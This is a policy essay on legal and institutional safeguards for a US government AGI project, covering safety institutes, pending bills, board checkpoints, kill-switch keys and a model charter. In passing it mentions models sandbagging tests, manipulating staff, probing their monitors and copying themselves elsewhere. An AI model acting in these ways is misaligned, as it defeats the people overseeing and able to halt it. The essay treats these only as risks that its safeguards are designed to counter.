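A Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, but in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to serious threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, with less attention to matters such as bias. The United States changed the name and mission of its own institute in much the same direction four months later.

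Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American center's, and its staff at more than three times. Its figure for the American center, about $15 million, includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. That implies a British budget of somewhat under $90 million, close to the $80 million implied by the Associated Press. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center.

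The British institute has lasted because both main parties wanted it and because companies and other agencies use its work, not because of any legal protection. It is an office inside a government department, with no regulatory powers and no statute of its own, and a minister could shrink it fairly easily. It has not yet faced a government that disliked it, so its record is weak evidence of how it would cope with one.

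| Route of reversal | United States | United Kingdom | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an executive order | Trump ended the reporting rules on his first day | No such order | Nothing |
| Reinterpretation | Two new names and a mission that includes opposing foreign regulation | One new name and a narrower mission | Nothing in either country |
| Dismissal | The White House removed a director after four days | No known case | Nothing, since neither director had a protected term |
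| Vacancy | An acting director since July 2026 | An interim director appointed in September 2025 | Nothing |
| Reorganization | Staff report informally to the White House | The institute stayed in its department | Nothing |
| Neglect | A flat budget and an end to public reports | A much larger budget | In the US, Congress kept up the appropriation but did not raise it |

The American center stayed open, although agencies that the executive creates on its own are usually the easiest to close. OpenAI publicly asked for a stronger center, and members of both parties in Congress wanted to make it permanent. This support may have helped keep the center open, but it did not protect the director or the reports.

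### What the US government runs now

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy is linking its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and using them to train AI models meant to speed up research. It looks more like a state AGI project than any other current arrangement does, since the government directs the work and owns many of the machines, but its purpose is to give scientists better tools. A later president could revoke the order, though the laboratories would remain.

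The White House accord is a one-page agreement that Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits," including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also said they would try to keep their systems from hacking into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called the promises "morally binding," but no law enforces them, and as of November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance.

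On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do under its existing powers. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. The force's work may then be extended or moved elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

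None of these is a state AGI project. Private companies are building the most capable systems, and the government is using them, testing some of them and asking their makers to act responsibly. The term "super intelligence" doesn't change this, because the September order defines it the same way federal law already defines artificial intelligence.

### Bills before the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members take their seats in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, ending debate in the Senate would take four Republican senators, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Rob Wiblin, who hosts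 the 80,000 Hours podcast and favors much stricter rules, suggests funding the center through a spending or defense bill that the president can't easily veto.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the center in law. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June 2026, and none of the other bills discussed here has advanced as far. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call (2026)), though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million.

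A statute would have stopped Lutnick from abolishing the center, but he never tried to. It would have protected the center's public reports only if it had also required the center to publish them. The bill calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department, because the department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

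The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules and license the organizations that assess the very largest developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and secretaries can ordinarily dismiss officials they appoint.

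Some of the bill's duties would be fairly hard for a hostile administration to neglect. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days, which gives courts a clear deadline to enforce. State attorneys general, whom no president can dismiss, could choose to receive companies' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. Their role is probably the bill's best protection against political turnover.

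Other parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would be easier to use against its purpose. The under secretary could raise the computing power and spending thresholds above which the law covers a developer, but the bill mentions no power to lower them. However, the thresholds must still cover the developers who pose a catastrophic risk, so a court could strike down a blatant exemption.

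The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. If the secretary did nothing, the work would continue, and no other federal official could restrict the model on those grounds. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so much of the bill might not apply to a government AGI project.

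The FRONTIER Act was still in committee at the end of November. Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The introduced version would bar states from adding their own rules on the same subjects, which would remove a backup if federal enforcement collapsed. Trahan's November 19 outline would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not published new bill text by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

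The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Once the Department of Homeland Security had written the rules, that duty would bind companies even if a later administration did not care about it. However, the department could choose whether to order a shutdown after a serious incident. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would not cover a secret government system. In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before January 3.

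Proposals for an independent agency are less developed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, has also proposed an independent safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

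Under the Sanders and Casar bill, deadlock would keep the pause in force, so opponents would need a new law to end it. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the agency's leaders at will. That would make the agency easier to capture than the pause would be to end, so the public would be best protected before the agency opened.

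## Choosing protections for safety commitments in a state AGI project

Most of the bills before Congress deal with private companies, so a state AGI project would need its own safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) offers a fairly complete set in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance, and assumed the US government had already taken direct control of AGI development, without arguing that it should.

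### Reports, halts and checkpoints

Under her design, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and also whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability or "effective compute" had grown by a set multiple. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements such as better algorithms. In 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a project scaled up a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

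An AI ability should trigger a report well before it is dangerous enough to trigger a halt, so that leaders have time to react. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Any worker could halt a training run by asking a designated duty officer to stop it. The worker would then have perhaps an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would ultimately decide whether to resume. The duty officer should have no contact with the model, in case the model has learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same officer, because the data centers would have no outside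 connection for a remote shutdown.

Staff might halt the work too often, by mistake or as sabotage, but a one-hour halt would cause little delay. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance per year of calling a needless halt, the project would lose about ten hours a year.

Even if nobody raised an alarm, the project would have to stop at several checkpoints: before training, after the first main phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving the model access to new systems, data or computing power. At each one, the technical teams would give the board a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

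Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced systems in time, so she expects pauses. An administration in a hurry would therefore come into conflict with the board early and repeatedly.

### What *Slaughter* leaves of the board

Her board would consist of civilian experts, like the safety board for the nuclear weapons plants, but Congress would give it the legal power to forbid a step as well as advise against it. The board would judge only whether a step was technically safe, and would leave strategy and diplomacy to others.

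Nine months after she published the design, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The FTC regulates companies, while her board would supervise the government's own project, but that difference probably wouldn't protect the board. The Court wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions but may not "foist those agencies upon the President." A board that can stop a president's own project is foisted on the president at least as much as the FTC was.

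The checkpoint rule is more likely to survive than the members are to keep their jobs. If the law requires four votes on a five-seat board before anyone can spend federal money on the next stage, a president who dismisses opponents will be short of votes until the Senate confirms replacements. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Senate can stop a board from acting by not confirming nominees.

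The protection now depends on the Senate rather than on the members' tenure. If the president's party controls the Senate, the protection may last only a few months. The rule also does not stop members from voting yes because they expect to lose their jobs if they vote no.

A founder could also write into a new statute that permission to train new systems ends if a court strikes down the board's veto. In a footnote to *Slaughter*, the majority left open for later cases the argument that Congress would rather have had no agency than one whose members the president could dismiss. The provision could settle that question in advance.

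### Partners, shareholders and markets

Other designs give someone outside the US government a share of control. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which he describes as work in progress. A group of democracies would build AGI together, with the United States holding 52% of the votes and eight other founding countries, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, sharing 15%.

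Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Companies could buy shares but not vote them, so their purchases could raise the American share of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 68%, and could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Only the need for six founders to agree would then constrain it, unless the treaty fixed its share of the votes at 52%.

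The physical safeguards look more durable. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. A president could still give notice to leave the treaty, but by leaving, the United States might lose half of the machines and the use of the model. Few of the treaties that presidents have left involved a comparable loss.

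MacAskill mainly wants to stop one country from dominating the world, and his plan protects safety tests less directly. Starting a training run is not on his list of major decisions, although the project's general safety policy would need two-thirds of the votes. The treaty would also be temporary, and its members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

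In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. He argues that property law may be more reliable than an institution invented for AGI, and that rich and powerful shareholders would resist any attempt to seize the companies. The US government could still regulate them and stop unsafe work.

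To deter a seizure, Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, which they would use to send regular signals to the data centers. The machines would run only while enough signals arrived. If six countries had keys and the machines needed three signals, four countries would have to stay silent to stop the work. If the machines needed five, any two could stop it.

Bostrom designed the keys to protect investors, but they also suit safety commitments because the machines stop when nobody acts. His other measures could make safety harder to enforce. For example, he wants the government to promise never to nationalize the company, which would leave a later government with fewer ways to intervene if it found regulation inadequate.

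In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes government ownership of AI developers, whether outright or through softer arrangements such as equity stakes. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas under government ownership officials would have to pick which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He would rely instead on taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

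Thierer's argument has some force for safety as well as innovation. A government that owns the builder has to enforce its rules against itself, which the Atomic Energy Commission did badly. But a president can also fail to enforce rules on private companies, and Kavanaugh argued in the Yucca Mountain case that presidents have more freedom to do that than to ignore their own legal duties. Competing companies also have a reason to skip tests. Hastings-Woodhouse says one advantage of a single project is that it could set one threshold for halting without the risk of a less careful company overtaking it.

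Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a US national project highly dangerous however officials organize it, and would prefer an internationally agreed halt. They list as open questions how such a project could ensure that people follow its commitments, and how it could remain able to slow down under military and commercial pressure. They also suggest that a project that found its strategy too dangerous could switch to building the technology for enforcing a halt. A founder who takes these concerns seriously should avoid any protection that commits the government to finishing the system.

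### When one person can defeat two safeguards

A founder will want at least two safeguards for each commitment, but a second one may add very little. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing during a presidential term. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

If both fail only when the same person decides to defeat them, the chance that both fail is still 30%, so the second safeguard adds no protection. These numbers and the ones below are illustrative.

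Real safeguards are usually somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone defeats both at once. To keep each safeguard's total at 30%, its chance of failing for other reasons must be about 22% in the remaining cases. The chance of losing both is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22² ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

A third safeguard of the same kind would reduce this only to about 11%, because the 10% would remain. Engineers call it common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several safeguards. Once a project has two decent safeguards, finding any person or law that could defeat both is usually more useful than adding a third.

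The board and the testing laboratory share a weakness, because a president who can dismiss the board can also tell the energy secretary not to renew the laboratory's contract. Hastings-Woodhouse's duty officer creates a similar problem, since junior staff and the president would both have to stop the work through that one person. An officer who ignored them would block both kinds of halt. Adding a second officer with a different employer would reduce this risk at little expense.

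Congress could also make several protections fail at once by cutting off funding for the board, the laboratory and the incident reports in a single sentence of a spending bill.

### Matching five commitments to devices

The table applies this to five commitments that a state AGI project might make. In each row, different people control the two devices.

| Commitment | Likely route of reversal | Best device | Second device, under different control | Accountability repair |
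|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a risk threshold | Reinterpretation, as officials redefine the threshold or a failed test | A statutory duty to get four board votes before spending money on the next stage | A treaty that gives partner governments keys to the computers | Congress may lift a halt for one named system by recorded vote |
| Outside testing | Neglect, as officials delay access or let the testers' contract lapse | A contractor-operated laboratory that does no building | A treaty right for an allied government's institute to test the same systems | Legislative audit of the laboratory, with access to its records |
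| Incident reports to the legislature | Reinterpretation, as officials decide that an event was not an "incident" | A statutory duty on a named official, with a deadline in hours | GAO auditors at the site, whose head the president can't dismiss alone | A yearly public count of incidents, with secret details left out |
| A fixed share of computing for safety research | Neglect, as managers relabel other work as safety research | A contractor-operated laboratory that has its own machines | A no-year appropriation from Congress for its staff and electricity | Comply-or-explain, with a yearly review of the share |
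| Protected dissent | Dismissal, or loss of a security clearance | A statutory duty to hear dissenters and not to punish them | Contracts that entitle punished dissenters to a fixed payment, which courts can enforce | A time limit on each case and a published summary of outcomes |

A treaty appears twice because the president and Congress together can undo almost any domestic protection. But a government might refuse to give foreigners keys to its most important computers. A weaker substitute would be to require the data center to get operating permits from the state it is in, as Congress did for the plants that destroyed chemical weapons. The president can't dismiss a state regulator, although Congress could repeal the permit requirement.

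A share of computing power is the easiest of these promises to make and one of the easiest to break quietly. In 2023 OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, and Fortune reported a year later that the team had never received it. The promise also has to cover a share of the computing power the project uses each month, rather than a fixed amount. If safety researchers get a fixed 20,000 of a project's 100,000 chips, their share falls from 20% to 2.5% when the project grows to 800,000 chips. Putting the researchers' machines in another building under another employer also helps, because a manager who wants them back then has to ask openly.

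The share of computing power reserved for safety research is better protected by a comply-or-explain rule than by an absolute one, because the right share is a guess and safety research may sometimes be short of people rather than chips.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends handling dissent with the system the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for technical disagreements. A panel of three, ideally including experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews the objection. She would also let a surrogate present the case so the dissenter could stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has discouraged people from using such channels elsewhere.

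Existing law may not protect people who use dissent channels. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, has called their protection "untested." The law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hastings-Woodhouse favors protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

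Even a better statute would leave a gap, because courts have been very reluctant to review decisions about security clearances since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988. A contract could avoid this problem by promising, say, three years' pay to any worker who loses a clearance soon after objecting. A judge could enforce that promise without deciding whether the government was right to withdraw the clearance. The contract should also bar the contractor from passing the cost on to the government.

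### Twelve doublings in one term

AI systems may improve much faster than officials can revise the rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete half of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each estimated that measures of this kind were doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length would double 12 times in a four-year presidential term, a 4,096-fold increase. If the best system could complete a one-hour task on inauguration day, the best system at the end of the term could complete a task that would take a person about two working years.

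The table shows how far such a measure would move during processes described earlier.

| Process | Approximate time | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules under the FRONTIER Act's deadline | 6 months | 1.5 | 3 times |
| Waiting for one seat to open on a five-seat board with five-year terms | 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| Adding the Novichok nerve agents to a treaty's list | 20 months | 5 | 32 times |
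| Getting a court order in the Yucca Mountain case | 36 months | 9 | 512 times |
| A presidential term | 48 months | 12 | 4,096 times |

These figures are less reliable than they look. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Systems still fail half of the tasks at their measured length, and test tasks tend to be tidier than real work. Doubling the length of task a system can finish also does not double the danger. If each doubling took eight months instead of four, task length would grow 64-fold over a term.

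Testers can also be wrong about what a system can do. Models may deliberately perform badly on a test, and Barnett and Scher note that nobody knows how to establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. A statute that tied every safeguard to a single measure would be unwise.

Even the slower rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a term. A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can build the same system with less. MacAskill proposes a threshold of 10²⁷ computing operations, which the international organization he proposes could adjust. That would keep the threshold current, but it would also let officials in a hurry raise it. A safer rule would halve the threshold each year unless a supermajority of the board voted to keep it. Hastings-Woodhouse's reporting rule should stay useful longer, because it requires a new report each time effective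 compute, which accounts for better algorithms, grows by a set multiple. She would still have the project review and update the multiple regularly.

Bostrom expects that ordinary regulation alone will not keep up if AI advances very quickly. Much will then depend on the judgment of whoever holds the key posts, and he suggests that the company meet regularly with a government task force or have officials working inside it. He is probably right about the speed, but those officials are the people a new president can replace most easily. A default that stops the work is slower and cruder than good judgment, but it still works after the people with good judgment have left.

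Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. If it does, the safeguards that matter will be those in place when the project starts, since a new board could easily spend its first year waiting for members.

### Secrecy

A state AGI project would probably be at least partly secret, which would leave few people able to notice a broken commitment. A court can't hear a case until somebody learns they have been harmed. Reporters need sources, who may go to prison for talking. As Bostrom points out, only a few congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and even they learned very little about it. Harry Truman, the vice president, was not told until Franklin Roosevelt died.

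Secrecy can also make several protections fail at once, because one decision to classify a test result can prevent the courts, the press and the legislature from acting on it. The best remedy is to publish facts that would be of little use to rivals. A project could announce whether a system passed each test, how many times staff halted work, and what share of computing went to safety research, without revealing how any system works.

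The project needs people with security clearances to read its classified reports, some of whom don't answer to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise. The Inspector General Act of 1978 already requires the defense secretary to send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year, with public versions following within 60 days. But a president can dismiss an inspector general, so GAO should receive the same documents. If the leaders of both parties receive reports at the same time, neither party can suppress one alone.

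Outsiders might also notice physical signs of a training run. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether watching a nearby power grid could reveal one. Foreign governments with keys would at least know whether the computers were supposed to be running.

### A model charter

A president could set up a project and its safety rules by executive order, but the next president could cancel them the same way. The Super Intelligence Force is a current example, since it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The charter below would therefore have to be a statute, and its fifth clause would also need a treaty.

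1. **Scope.** This charter covers any AI system above the computing threshold that a federal agency builds, buys or pays for. The threshold falls by half each year unless four members of the five-seat Safety Board vote to keep it.
2. **Permission.** Permission to train or use covered systems ends on March 31 after each congressional election unless Congress renews it. Every other clause stays in force.
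3. **Checkpoints.** Nobody may spend federal money to train a covered system, use it or give it new access until four board members have approved a written safety case for that step.
4. **Tests.** A separate laboratory runs the official tests and sends the results to the board, the builders and GAO at the same time. Two board members may add a test for one year. Removing a test takes four.
5. **Keys.** The computers run only while at least four of six partner governments send a weekly signal.
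6. **Halts.** Any worker may halt a system for one hour, and any board member for three days. The president may order a halt of any length. Restarting after more than three days takes four board votes.
7. **Reports.** The laboratory's director reports every failed test, halt and serious incident within 24 hours to GAO and to the leaders of both parties in each chamber. The director publishes pass or fail results within 30 days.
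8. **Computing.** The laboratory receives a fifth of the computing power that the project uses each month. The board may approve a smaller share if it publishes its reasons.
9. **Dissent.** Anyone working on the project may take a safety objection to a panel outside their chain of command, which must rule within ten days. Anyone who loses a job or clearance within two years of objecting receives three years' pay, unless the employer proves an unrelated cause.
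10. **Emergencies.** The president may skip one checkpoint for 14 days by a signed order that gives reasons and reaches Congress the same day. A second order for the same system requires a new law.
11. **Court rulings.** If a court strikes down the third clause, permission to train or use covered systems ends.

### Testing the charter

A new president who wants the system quickly and thinks the board is in the way could dismiss three members, which would leave two and stop the project at its next checkpoint. A friendly Senate might confirm more cooperative members within a few months, and they could then approve weak safety cases and remove tests. The laboratory would still report its results, and GAO and the other party's leaders would still see them. Three of the partner governments could also stop the machines by staying silent.

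The president could get around this by pressuring the partners, letting the laboratory's contract run out, or declaring that the charter interferes with the president's powers as commander in chief and ordering the engineers to remove the locks. Nobody has shown that such locks would withstand a determined government that controls the building. Officials who spent money that Congress had forbidden them to spend would not risk prosecution by a Justice Department that answered to the same president. They might worry more about prosecution under the next president, so here a change of government would help the safeguard, unless the outgoing president pardoned them first.

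The charter does very little to stop a president who wants to end the project, because its sixth clause deliberately lets the president halt it indefinitely.

A hostile legislature can do more damage with less effort. If one chamber opposes the project, it can refuse to renew the permission, and the work stops at the end of March while the duties to test and report continue. If it instead opposes the testers and cuts their budget, the board will lack the results it needs to approve a safety case, so the builders should stop too. But if both chambers and the president want to go faster, they can use a spending bill to suspend the third clause. Only the partners' keys, the dissenters' contracts and any embarrassment caused by the published results would then restrain them.

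A legislature can also weaken incident reporting by treating every report as a scandal, because staff will then look for reasons not to write one. This is a risk from January 2027, when a Republican president will face Democratic majorities in Congress that Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts will investigate AI companies. The charter reduces the risk a little by requiring reports of every halt, including trivial ones, so that a single report is less likely to indicate a serious problem.

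In an emergency, everyone may agree to break the rules. Suppose intelligence agencies warn that a rival state is about three weeks from using a system that could disable American power grids. The project's own new system might help defend them, but the board needs a month to judge it. The president signs an order under the tenth clause and starts using the system that afternoon. Congress learns of it the same day. The two weeks run out before the rival is expected to act, so the president needs either a new law or four board votes to keep using it.

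The compromise of 14 days may be too short for the emergency, but it is long enough for a dangerous system to copy itself elsewhere. The partners could refuse their signals, which would protect the world from a reckless president but would also anger an honest one. In a race between states, presidents might also come to see every month as an emergency. The limit of one order per system would restrain them only if "new system" were strictly defined. Otherwise, the project could make a small change and start the 14 days again.

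The charter works much faster if the emergency is the system itself. A junior engineer who sees the model probing its monitors at night can have it stopped within minutes, provided the duty officer answers and obeys. The State Department regularly rehearses CRITIC messages and aims to deliver them in under ten minutes. An AGI project could rehearse halts too, with GAO timing them, and learn before an emergency whether the officer will stop the machines.
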